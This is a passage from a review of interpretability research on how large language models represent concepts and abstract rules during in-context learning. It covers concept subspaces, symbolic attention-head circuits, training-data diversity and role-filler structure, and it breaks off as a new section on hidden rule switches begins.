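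Evidence that a model uses an abstract concept must therefore show that the same heads or directions both represent the concept consistently across formats and affect the model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on "small" comes closer to this, because the same features changed the answers in several languages. The subspace other researchers found with description tasks must meet the same requirement.

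Even then, the model may have already learned the concept in training. Nadaf found that steering worked best on tasks the models could already do fairly well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. This suggests that a function vector mostly selects an ability learned in training. An antonym vector is therefore weak evidence that a model can build a representation of a rule that is new to it.

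## Inferring a word from its description

In a reverse dictionary task, a model has to work out which concept a description refers to and then name it, whereas giving an antonym only requires transforming a word already in the prompt. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the reverse dictionary task to look for a part of the activations that holds the inferred concept, and tested whether models use it.

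A prompt might contain the examples "a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe" and "dried grape ⇒ raisin", followed by "a small guitar having four strings ⇒", which the model should complete with "ukulele". Xu and colleagues illustrate the task with "Earth's natural satellite", where the answer is "moon".

The test items came from *THINGS* (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019), a database of 1,854 concepts for everyday objects that people could name from a photograph, with definitions from WordNet. The database leaves out celestial bodies, so the moon itself is not a test item. Xu and colleagues drew the examples from a random fifth of the concepts and tested models on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the word or a listed synonym. Llama 3.1 70B answered 74.56% correctly with one example and 87.95% with 24, and further examples added little.

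The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they can't teach it what a ukulele is. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, found that accuracy across 15 open models was on average 25.2% lower when the prompt had no examples and only added "can be called as" to the description.

Another experiment tested whether models just copy from the examples. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, included the test description among the examples but paired it with a wrong answer, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, Llama 3 70B repeated the wrong answer, as an induction circuit would. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word. The smaller Llama 3 8B was much worse at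 ignoring the wrong answer.

The 2025 study also made the task harder for Llama 3 70B:

| Test material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original definitions | 89.45% |
| Definitions reworded by GPT-3.5 | 83.00% |
| Original definitions with all words shuffled | 77.52% |
| 21,402 WordNet concepts, including verbs and abstract words | 71.59% |

The result for shuffled definitions is a reason for caution. The words "guitar", "small", "four" and "strings" suggest a ukulele in any order, so a model can often find the answer without working out how the words fit together. Shuffling did lower accuracy by 12 points, so the model makes some use of word order.

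### Similarity to human judgments

In the 2025 study, Xu and colleagues took the activation at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the inferred concept. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare how the model arranged the concepts after different numbers of examples. The arrangement after 120 examples had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement after one example and 0.97 with the arrangement after 24.

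This arrangement resembles human judgments. Across 999 pairs of words, the similarity between the model's representations correlated at 0.776 with human ratings, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. In another test, the model's representations matched people's choice of the odd one out of three objects 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%. Mismatches were most common when people had judged by color or texture, which are not directly available to a model trained only on text.

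The representations also contained finer information, such as the relative sizes of animals. The researchers subtracted the representation of an ant from that of a whale and rated other animals by how far they lay along the resulting direction. Across 52 pairs of a category and a feature, the median correlation between these kinds of ratings and human ratings was 0.817.

These results are good evidence that the representations track concepts, but weaker evidence of abstraction beyond the training text. People wrote that text, so a model could learn their sense of similarity from how they use words. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. Models can build a structure from the prompt without using it, so the 2026 study needed interventions to test for use.

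### Extracting a shared subspace

For each concept, Xu and colleagues recorded the activation at the final arrow at every layer. They then compared the directions that accounted for 95% of the variance at each layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, these directions changed quickly until about layers 36 to 40 and then stayed fairly similar, so the researchers looked for a shared subspace in layers 38 to 79.

To find it, they used generalized canonical correlation analysis. This method assigns each concept one set of coordinates and looks for a way to read the same coordinates from every layer. In symbols, it minimizes

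Σ ‖G − X_ℓ W_ℓ‖², subject to GᵀG = I

X_ℓ is a table of activations at layer ℓ, with one row per concept. G contains the shared coordinates, and W_ℓ contains the weights used to predict them from X_ℓ. The formula sums the squared errors over the chosen layers. The condition GᵀG = I keeps the coordinates from overlapping and prevents the useless solution in which they are all zero. The columns of W_ℓ define the subspace at layer ℓ.

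To choose the number of coordinates, they shuffled the concepts separately at each layer 500 times, which destroyed any real match between layers. They kept the components that the layers shared more strongly than in 95% of the shuffles. This gave a 1,180-dimensional subspace of the 8,192-dimensional activation space.

That is 14% of the dimensions, but 1,854 points can vary along at most 1,853 directions, so the subspace includes at least 64% of the directions along which these concepts could differ. Xu and colleagues also say that their method favors directions with high variance. The subspace is therefore closer to a record of most differences between queries than to a compact code for concepts.

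The subspace has no sharp boundary. The researchers tested sizes from 64 to 2,048 dimensions, and larger subspaces had stronger effects on the model's answers. The 2,048-dimensional subspace recovered more of the lost performance than the 1,180-dimensional one, but its arrangement of concepts depended more on the examples in the prompt.

### Patching, removing and isolating it

The researchers spoiled prompts in three ways, by replacing the descriptions in the examples, the words in the examples, or the query. While the model processed a spoiled prompt, they took one layer's activation and replaced only the part inside the subspace with the same part from the intact prompt:

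h_patched = h_spoiled + P(h_intact − h_spoiled)

P is the projection onto the subspace. If *p* is the probability of the right word, the share of performance recovered is

(log p_patched − log p_spoiled) / (log p_intact − log p_spoiled)

Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.8 with the intact prompt, 0.05 with the spoiled one and 0.6 after patching. The recovery is then 90%, although the probability has regained only 73% of its loss. The best results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

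| What the researchers replaced | Recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 90.92% | about 40 |
| Words in the examples | 87.81% | about 40 |
| Query | 98.15% | about 42 |

Recovery is highest for the query, but this is also the least surprising result. By layer 42, the activation from the intact prompt may already encode "ukulele", in which case the patch supplies the answer along with everything else. The result shows where the inferred concept is represented, but not how the model inferred it.

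Xu and colleagues then removed the subspace component at one layer at a time. At the most sensitive layers, this lowered the log probability of the right word by more than 1, enough to reduce a probability of 0.8 to below 0.3. In the opposite test, they kept the subspace component and discarded the other 7,012 dimensions. Performance stayed close to normal at most layers and fell only in the last few.

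Performance did not collapse when the subspace was removed, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer. The researchers changed only the activation at the final arrow, so later attention heads may have read the description again. Removal also lowered performance less when the prompt contained more examples. Xu and colleagues suggest from their results that the model relies on the subspace more robustly as examples accumulate, but the smaller drop is at least as consistent with the model gaining other ways to reach the answer.

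The main weakness of these tests is that Xu and colleagues compared their subspace with random subspaces of the same size. On average, a random subspace of 1,180 dimensions captures 14% of the squared difference between two activations. The way they chose theirs should make it capture much more, so it would probably have a larger effect even if it had no special connection to concepts. A better control would be a subspace with similar variance, chosen for another reason.

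Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend using the effect of patching the whole activation as another reference. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If patching everything raises the log odds of an answer by 10 and a subspace accounts for 9, the rest accounts for about 1. Methods that train a subspace to have the largest possible effect often find one whose effect exceeds that of the whole activation, because patching the rest has the opposite effect. This problem does not apply to Xu and colleagues, who chose their subspace without looking at its effect on the output.

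Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised a related concern in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that a patch can change the answer by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This is less likely to be the full explanation for Xu and colleagues' subspace, because removing it caused damage, and removing a dormant pathway should have little effect.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, ran a stricter comparison on 34 factual relations, such as a country and its capital. Llama 3 8B answered 40.0% of the questions correctly without usable examples and 66.0% with good ones. Patching the whole activation at layer 30 raised accuracy from 40.0% to 65.5%. Patching a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, while patching the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%.

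Tang and colleagues also tried to make the model answer according to a different relation. This worked 58.8% of the time with the learned subspace, but only 3.3% of the time with a subspace of the same size from an unrelated task. The contrast is much clearer than in Xu and colleagues' experiment. However, layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and they chose directions that varied with the training targets. Their subspace may therefore carry a nearly finished answer rather than an abstract relation. Accuracy also doesn't measure changes that leave the top answer the same, so the other dimensions may have had some effect.

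### Moving an offset between contexts

In their most informative experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether the relation between two concepts stays the same when the prompt contains different examples. Suppose that in one context "crepe" has the coordinates (1, 1) and "raisin" has (4, 1), so the offset from "crepe" to "raisin" is (3, 0). A second context might rotate the whole arrangement by 90 degrees, putting "crepe" at (−1, 1) and "raisin" at (−1, 4). Adding the original offset to "crepe" would then give (2, 1), which is not the position of "raisin". Rotating the offset by 90 degrees gives (0, 3), and adding that to "crepe" gives the correct position, (−1, 4).

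The researchers learned the rotation between two contexts from one set of concepts and tested it on others. For each test pair, they calculated the offset in the first context, rotated it, and added the result to the original concept's activation in the second context. They then measured how much the log odds shifted towards the new word.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the average shift was largest around layer 44, at 17.13, which multiplies the odds of the new word over the original by roughly 27 million. If the odds had been a million to one for "crepe" over "raisin", they would become about 27 to one for "raisin". The shift was still 10.36 at layer 78. It was far larger than with random subspaces and close to the effect of an offset from the same context. The score compares only two words, so it doesn't show how often the new word became the model's top answer.

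This is the study's strongest evidence for reusable relations. Patching copies a concept's whole position within the subspace, but the transfer works only if two concepts are related in the same way in both contexts. As in Zhou and colleagues' work on English and German models, the rotation can't have created the match between these relations, and the researchers hadn't fitted it to the concepts they tested.

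A simpler explanation is that the offset raises the score of "raisin" and lowers that of "crepe" in much the same way regardless of context. We would then expect the strongest effect near the output. The effect peaks at layer 44 of 80, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

The experiment also examines relations between particular pairs, such as crepe and raisin, and doesn't test whether one offset works for many pairs. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) provides evidence on that point. They used the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings to transform activations in Llama 2 7B. Arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing then gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% without the transformation. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*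 (2026) reports that the structure of such offsets also transfers between models.

### Construction and use

To find out how the model builds the subspace, Xu and colleagues patched the outputs of individual attention heads. When they spoiled the examples, the most helpful heads were in layers 17 to 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Those before about layer 38 attended mainly to the descriptions, arrows and words in the examples. When they spoiled the query, the most helpful heads came later and attended mostly to the query. Heads in the last two layers attended mainly to the final arrow and may help turn the concept into a word.

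From this, Xu and colleagues propose two stages, in which earlier heads use the examples to construct the subspace and later layers use it to interpret the query and produce the answer. The important earlier heads wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads did, and their outputs were better aligned with what the subspace already contained. The two stages resemble the process that Bakalova and colleagues traced in Gemma 2 2B, where lower layers process the examples and higher layers collect the results. But the evidence for the stages is partly indirect. Attention shows where a head reads from, and patching shows that the head affects the answer, but neither shows that it does so by building the subspace. Removing the earlier heads and checking whether the subspace still forms would be a more direct test.

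The results were weaker in smaller models. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often had as much effect as the extracted one, or more. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on a well-defined subspace, while smaller ones spread the information more widely. The size of the subspaces complicates this comparison:

| Model | Activation dimensions | Subspace dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
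| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

A random subspace with 75% of the dimensions captures about 75% of any difference between activations, so it is a much harder baseline to beat than a subspace with 14%. This may explain part of the apparent effect of scale, but not all of it, because the transferred offsets also had smaller effects in the smaller models, whatever the baseline. *Context Is King* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another setting, where models readily form a new arrangement from context, but how cleanly they use it depends on scale.

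### Familiar concepts in new prompts

The model had already learned about ukuleles and raisins in training. Its training data probably also included many of the definitions, because WordNet is public. The 83% accuracy on reworded definitions shows that the model doesn't need the exact text, but those definitions still describe objects it learned about in training. Each prompt contains a new selection of examples, but this is only mildly novel because the task and the meanings of the words stay the same. The transfer of offsets is therefore good evidence of invariance across prompts, but it doesn't show that a model can place a new concept in the same arrangement.

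Xu and colleagues repeated their main analyses on four other tasks, using data from the work on function vectors: giving antonyms, a country's capital, a landmark's country and a national park's state. The pattern was broadly the same, with a shared subspace appearing around layers 38 to 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. The results cover more tasks but don't test a new kind of novelty, because the model knew these facts too. Finding a subspace in each task also doesn't show that all the tasks use the same one.

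Definitions are also unusually helpful descriptions, because they are meant to identify one thing. In the 2024 study, Llama 2 13B found the right word for 74% of 200 descriptions people had written, compared with 43% for an older model trained specifically for the task. But Xu and colleagues point out that everyday descriptions are often less complete. In their example, a hiker glimpses sharp spikes disappearing into the woods. The animal could be a hedgehog or a porcupine, and a listener would have to keep both in mind or ask how long the spikes were.

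## Rules over arbitrary symbols

A model can work out "ukulele" from a description because it already knows about ukuleles. Researchers can remove this advantage by building a task from tokens that have nothing to do with one another. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts like this one:

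iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^

The right continuation is "ks", because both complete lines follow the pattern ABA, in which the third token repeats the first. Other prompts followed the pattern ABB, where the answer would be "ixe". The psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to study whether seven-month-old infants learn rules.

With two complete lines as examples, the model was right 95% of the time. It can't have memorized the answers, because 30,000 possible tokens would give about 7 × 10²⁶ ways to fill the six places in such a prompt. An ordinary induction circuit can't explain the result either, because "ixe" has not appeared earlier in the prompt, so there is no continuation to copy. The ABA pattern is much less novel than the combinations of tokens, since phrases such as "day by day" also follow it.

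### Three groups of attention heads

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. From the positions that match best, it brings back another vector, the value. A head can therefore search for one kind of information and bring back another. The circuit that Yang and colleagues found depends on this. For the prompt above, it works as follows:

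1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third token of each line with the tokens before it. The second "iac" matches the first one. The value that comes back mainly contains the place of the match in the line, not the identity of the token. This gives the second "iac" the role A, and the second "ptest" gets the same role.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last token of each complete line, collect the role A from both, and predict that A comes next.
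3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look for the token that has the role A in the unfinished line. They find "ks" and copy it to the output.

In an ABB prompt, the third token matches the second, so the model predicts role B and the retrieval heads copy "ixe". In both cases, the model predicts a role before it looks up the token that fills it, much as a computer program refers to a variable before reading its value.

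The heads' attention patterns fit this account. The symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA lines and to the second in ABB lines, and did so more sharply in the second example. Yang and colleagues also tried longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, to test how symbolic induction heads locate the tokens they need. These heads seem to rely more on a token's place in its line than on the role that comes before it, so they resemble an ordinary induction circuit less than their name suggests.

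### Changing the rule but not the answer

When researchers patch activations from one prompt into another, the patch may simply carry the answer with it. Yang and colleagues avoided this by pairing prompts that follow different rules but have the same answer:

| Rule | First line | Second line | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
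| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

They patched activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activations carry the token "ks", the answer should stay the same. If they carry the role B, the model should choose the second token of its own unfinished line, "ixe", which is the right answer to neither prompt. For each head, they calculated

s = (patched score of "ixe" − patched score of "ks") − (original score of "ixe" − original score of "ks")

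Suppose the model gives "ks" a score of 12 and "ixe" a score of 8, and patching changes these to 10 and 11. The score of "ixe" minus the score of "ks" rises from −4 to 1, so s = 1 − (−4) = 5. Heads with clearly positive scores appeared in early layers at the ends of the complete lines, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers instead kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished line. This is a cleaner test than the patching in the reverse dictionary experiments.

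Removing the heads confirmed that the model needs them. When Yang and colleagues removed heads starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect.

A linear probe was also trained to tell role A from role B on prompts with one set of tokens, then tested on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was 98.6% accurate on the outputs of symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% accurate on those of symbolic induction heads. The abstraction heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens as well as the role.

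With only two rules, however, each rule always gives the third token a different role. The heads might therefore represent either "this token has role A" or the simpler instruction "copy from the first place in the line". Neither depends on which tokens are used, but the instruction is much more limited than a variable in algebra, which can appear anywhere in an expression.

Yang and colleagues found the three groups of heads in all nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested. Four versions of GPT-2 did poorly on the task and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in letter-string analogies and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, but often in different heads. The scores of symbolic induction heads for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other. The model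 seems to repeat a similar arrangement of heads for different relations instead of using one general mechanism for all of them.

Symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Symbolic induction scores correlated strongly with function vector scores (0.86) but only weakly with ordinary induction scores (0.11). Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors changed when the question format changed. With the ABA and ABB prompts, the heads that produce function vectors carry much the same information when the tokens change. But those prompts all had the same layout, so this result doesn't show that the information is also independent of format.

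### What the examples contribute

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how the circuit changes as a prompt includes more examples. Gemma 2 2B was right 17% of the time with one ABA example and 99% of the time with ten. Mostly the same heads mattered in both cases, but their effects grew as much as eightfold.

Wessel then took the outputs of these heads from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with one. Accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Patching only the retrieval heads raised it to 67%, but the two prompts shared tokens, so those heads may have just carried over the answer. A test with no examples gives better evidence. The prompt was only an unfinished line, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", and Wessel patched 16 of the model's 208 heads. Outputs from an ABA prompt raised the rate of ABA answers from 1% to 56%, and outputs from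 an ABB prompt raised the rate of ABB answers from 8% to 73%. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised the ABA rate only to 18%.

Wessel also patched symbolic induction heads between prompts that had no tokens in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching raised accuracy on ABA to 83% whether or not the prompts shared tokens. Without shared tokens, the effect was 69% as large as with them in Gemma 2 2B, and 52% as large in Qwen 3 4B. The smaller models evidently mix the rule with information about particular tokens.

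These results suggest that the examples strengthen a signal in a circuit that the model already has. Function vectors had a similar effect when Wessel added one to Gemma's activations without any examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, but it fell to 13% when the retrieval heads were also removed. This agrees with Nadaf's finding that function vectors mostly select abilities learned in training. The model infers from the prompt which rule applies and follows it using abilities it learned in training.

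### Training models from scratch

It is hard to vary the training data of Llama 3.1 to find out where such a circuit comes from. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, instead trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on only this task. Each prompt contained one three-token example followed by two more tokens. For "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22", the rule is ABB and the answer is "tok22".

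The trained model had three symbol abstraction heads in one early layer. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in a model with only two layers. Li and Webb's model did not develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Its early layers stored the last two tokens in separate subspaces, and its later layers rotated these subspaces according to the rule so that the right token reached the output. The experiments therefore address the origin of only the first stage of Llama's circuit.

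To measure whether a model represents roles independently of tokens, Li and Webb averaged the activation at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. For a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activation *z* at that position to

*z* − *z*_ABA + *z*_ABB

where *z*_ABA and *z*_ABB are the two averages. They did this at every layer at once, leaving the tokens unchanged, and made the opposite change for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule would give. In the example above, the answer should change from "tok22" to "tok7". A high flip rate means that a single difference between averages works for almost any choice of tokens.

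The flip rate increased with every kind of diversity in the training data:

| What varied | Flip rate with less diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Tokens tied to one role | Near 0% if all are tied | 98% if none are tied |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 tokens |
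| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |

The comparison by number of training examples is the least informative. Models trained on too few examples memorized them and failed on new prompts, so it isn't surprising that they also lacked a general representation of the rule. In the other comparisons, models with low flip rates still did well on new prompts from the same distribution.

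The comparison changed the length of the rules as well as their number. The two rules were three tokens long and the ten rules were five tokens long, such as ABABA and ABCBB, so the extra length may also have contributed. The flip rate of 5% is also sensitive to other details, since the models with untied tokens had a flip rate of 98%, apparently with the same two rules and the same vocabulary of 100.

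The length of training may be one of these details. With a small vocabulary, Li and Webb found that the flip rate rose sharply long after the model had learned to answer correctly. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first reached 95% accuracy, and needed about 6.5 times as many training steps before the rate rose. This resembles grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. A much smaller two-layer model already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the larger model used first.

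### Reversing the roles

The experiment with tied tokens illustrates such a shortcut. In its most extreme version, half of the tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. A model could then learn to check only the third token of a prompt, copying the fifth token if the third is a B token and the fourth if it is an A token. For example, if "tok13" and "tok7" are A tokens and "tok49" and "tok22" are B tokens, the model would correctly complete "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22" with "tok22". This shortcut works for every training prompt without checking whether a token is repeated.

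In the reversed-role test, the two groups of tokens exchange roles and the rules stay the same. The prompt might now be "tok49 tok13 tok13 tok22 tok7". This is still ABB, so the answer is "tok7". But the third token is now an A token, so the shortcut copies the fourth token, "tok22".

With a vocabulary of 100 and each token tied to one role, Li and Webb's models scored near the ceiling on ordinary test prompts but failed when the roles were reversed. Models with the same vocabulary but no tied tokens did well. Near-perfect accuracy on new prompts therefore didn't show whether a model had learned the rule or only which tokens usually fill which role. Telling these apart required a test that broke the link between tokens and roles. Developers of large language models rarely know which such links exist in the training data, so they may not know which test to run.

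Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed-role test even when all tokens were tied. Comparing two tokens may be easier to learn than the usual role of each of several thousand. But a model could also pass this test by choosing whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same group as the third. In the reversed prompt, "tok13" and "tok7" are both A tokens, so this shortcut gives the right answer, again without checking for repetition. A stricter test would draw all the tokens in each prompt from the same group.

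A model does not seem to need attention, which compares tokens directly, to learn these rules. Li and Webb tested a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and takes all the tokens as one long vector, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It also responded to tied tokens much as the transformer did, failing the reversed-role test with a vocabulary of 100 and passing it with 10,000. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Three transformers with altered attention or weight sharing had flip rates of 90 to 100%.

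Li and Webb conclude that diverse data matters more than architecture. The evidence about the mechanism inside the perceptron is weaker, because a perceptron has no separate activation for the third token and they had to add the difference between the averages to its entire hidden state. The result shows that the perceptron represents the rule in a way that works for many tokens, but not that it assigns a role to each token as an abstraction head does.

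They found a similar effect of diversity in a second task. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model has to answer "tall", the attribute that follows Bob. Swapping the model's internal label for the first pair with its label for the second changed the answer in 100% of cases when tokens could be either names or attributes. When each token had appeared in only one of these roles, the swap changed the answer in 44% of cases.

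### Copying by combining two heads

Copying a repeated sequence is an even simpler rule, which a very small model can learn. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained transformers with only one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks. In each training sequence, a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice among other random tokens. Some of the 64 possible tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the segments were 25 tokens long.

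A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common. A two-layer model began the same way, improving on ordinary sequences but not on the out-of-distribution test. It then abruptly learned to copy and improved on both.

Suppose "C" follows "B" in the first segment, and the model has just reached "B" in the second. The first-layer head has already added information about the previous token to each position, so the activation at "C" records that "B" came before it. The second-layer head uses this record to attend to "C" and copy it. This works for any token, as long as the second head reads from the same directions in activation space that the first writes to. Song and colleagues found that the two sets of directions aligned when the model began to pass the out-of-distribution test. They call the shared subspace a bridge, and propose that larger models also use such bridges to combine heads.

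The diversity of the training data mattered here as well. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740, the models did not learn the rule within 20,000 training steps. If the pool was small enough, they memorized the segments instead.

The study also tested existing language models on prompts containing arbitrary symbols whose meanings the models had to infer from context. For example, one symbol might label sports and another animals. According to the *Induction head poster* (2025), which summarizes the study, accuracy on out-of-distribution and reasoning prompts depended crucially on induction heads. The pattern was similar in more than ten models, which ranged from 36 million to 70 billion weights.

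This may still be compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that symbolic induction heads and ordinary induction heads barely overlap. A model might need ordinary induction heads for the copying part of a symbol task, even if other heads represent the rule. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) noted that induction heads can in some sense work out of distribution, as long as patterns from early in the prompt continue later. It is less clear how far this extends to abstract relations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that induction heads can predict sequences with several levels of repeated structure when other heads help them match contexts, but it left open whether such a circuit could infer an abstract relation from a few examples.

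*function induction and task generalization* describes a possible intermediate case. Its prompts contain deliberately wrong sums, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", and the expected answer is 7. The models do the ordinary addition and then add 1, a step they infer from the examples. Several heads each supply a different part of this step. The mechanism is similar to an ordinary induction circuit, but it carries over a function instead of copying a token.

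### Roles in sentences, sums and code

ABA and ABB have only two roles, while a sentence or a computer program can have many. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks represent these larger structures as pairs of roles and fillers. In "cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Adding the vectors for the words without their roles would give the same result for "dogs chase cats".

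One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s, is to combine each filler with its role before adding. If *f* is a filler's vector and *r* a role's vector, their tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is a grid that contains every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (4, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). For "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb, the sum of the two grids has (2, 1) in its first column and (4, 3) in its second. For "dogs chase cats", the columns are the other way around. McCoy and colleagues allow the network to stretch, rotate and shift this grid, so the full formula is

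E = W(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + b

Their method, DISCOVER, fits the vectors, W and b so that E is as close as possible to the network's own activations. It then replaces those activations with E and checks whether the network still gives the right output. The researchers have to propose the roles, such as "first letter from the left" or "subject of the sentence".

They first tried this on small networks of several types that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was defined by its distances from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the right output at least 97% of the time on average. When every letter had the same role, the approximation was poor. Defining roles by a letter's neighbors also worked less well than using distances, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so the good fit doesn't come only from having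 many adjustable numbers.

They then studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the part of each prompt that varied. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level.

The formula also lets researchers edit one part of a structure by subtracting one role-filler pair and adding another. For −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", moving "polite" from the object to the subject should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected output 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits only replace a number or a word, but those that change a role show that the model also uses information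 about structure.

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the network represents a filler and its role as separate parts. They fitted DISCOVER without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, then tested it on lists that contained them. It did much better than would be possible if each pair had its own unrelated vector. This held for almost all the networks and tasks, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS as one exception.

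But these pairs were new only to DISCOVER, because the network had trained on lists with C in third place. The same limitation applies to Yang, Saxe and Latham's probes for shape and color. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail on combinations that are new to them. In earlier work by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop an orderly representation only for the combinations in its training data. If so, a network could have the order that DISCOVER finds and still generalize poorly.

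The fit is also approximate, and it doesn't identify a unique set of roles, because a richer set can imitate a simpler one. A successful fit therefore shows that the proposed structure is sufficient to reproduce the network's behavior, but not that the network uses exactly those roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) proposes that neural network representations generally have this structure, and argues that this would explain the results of a range of interpretability methods.

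### Are the rules still familiar?

Someone who shares Jeremy Howard's view could object that diverse training data only makes the training distribution large enough to include the test, rather than helping a model go beyond it. This fairly describes Li and Webb's experiments, which tested models on the same rules they were trained on, with tokens from the training vocabulary, so only the combinations were new. The same objection applies to the circuit in Llama, because ordinary text contains many simple repetition patterns.

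But the objection doesn't explain why some models passed the reversed-role test and others failed, since all of them had trained on ABA and ABB. They differed in whether they had learned to apply these rules to tokens in unfamiliar roles, which is the kind of abstraction the test was meant to detect. The flip rate helps describe this difference but doesn't independently predict it, because Li and Webb measured it on the same reversed prompts.

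A harder test is to leave some rules out of training. He, Doshi and colleagues did this with rules of the form

z = ax + by (mod p)

where "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. If p is 7, a is 2 and b is 3, then x = 4 and y = 5 give 23, which leaves a remainder of 2. Each choice of a and b is a separate rule. They trained transformers on some of these rules and tested them on the others. As the number of training rules increased, the models went from handling only the rules they had trained on to handling new ones as well.

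This is better evidence of generalization than success on new tokens in a familiar pattern, and it shows that diverse training data can help a model with rules absent from that data. The new rules still belong to the same family, so one could still object, though less strongly, that the whole family is familiar. An equivalent experiment for repeated tokens would train a model on nine of Li and Webb's ten longer patterns and test it on the tenth. To pass, the model would have to work out the new pattern from the prompt rather than recognize one it was trained on.

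## Detecting a hidden switch of rules

In the experiments with arbitrary symbols, every example in a prompt followed the same rule. Neuroscientists also use tasks in which the rule changes partway through without notice. In June 2026, researchers adapted one of these tasks for language models and compared activations from sessions where the models coped with the change with those from sessions where they didn't.

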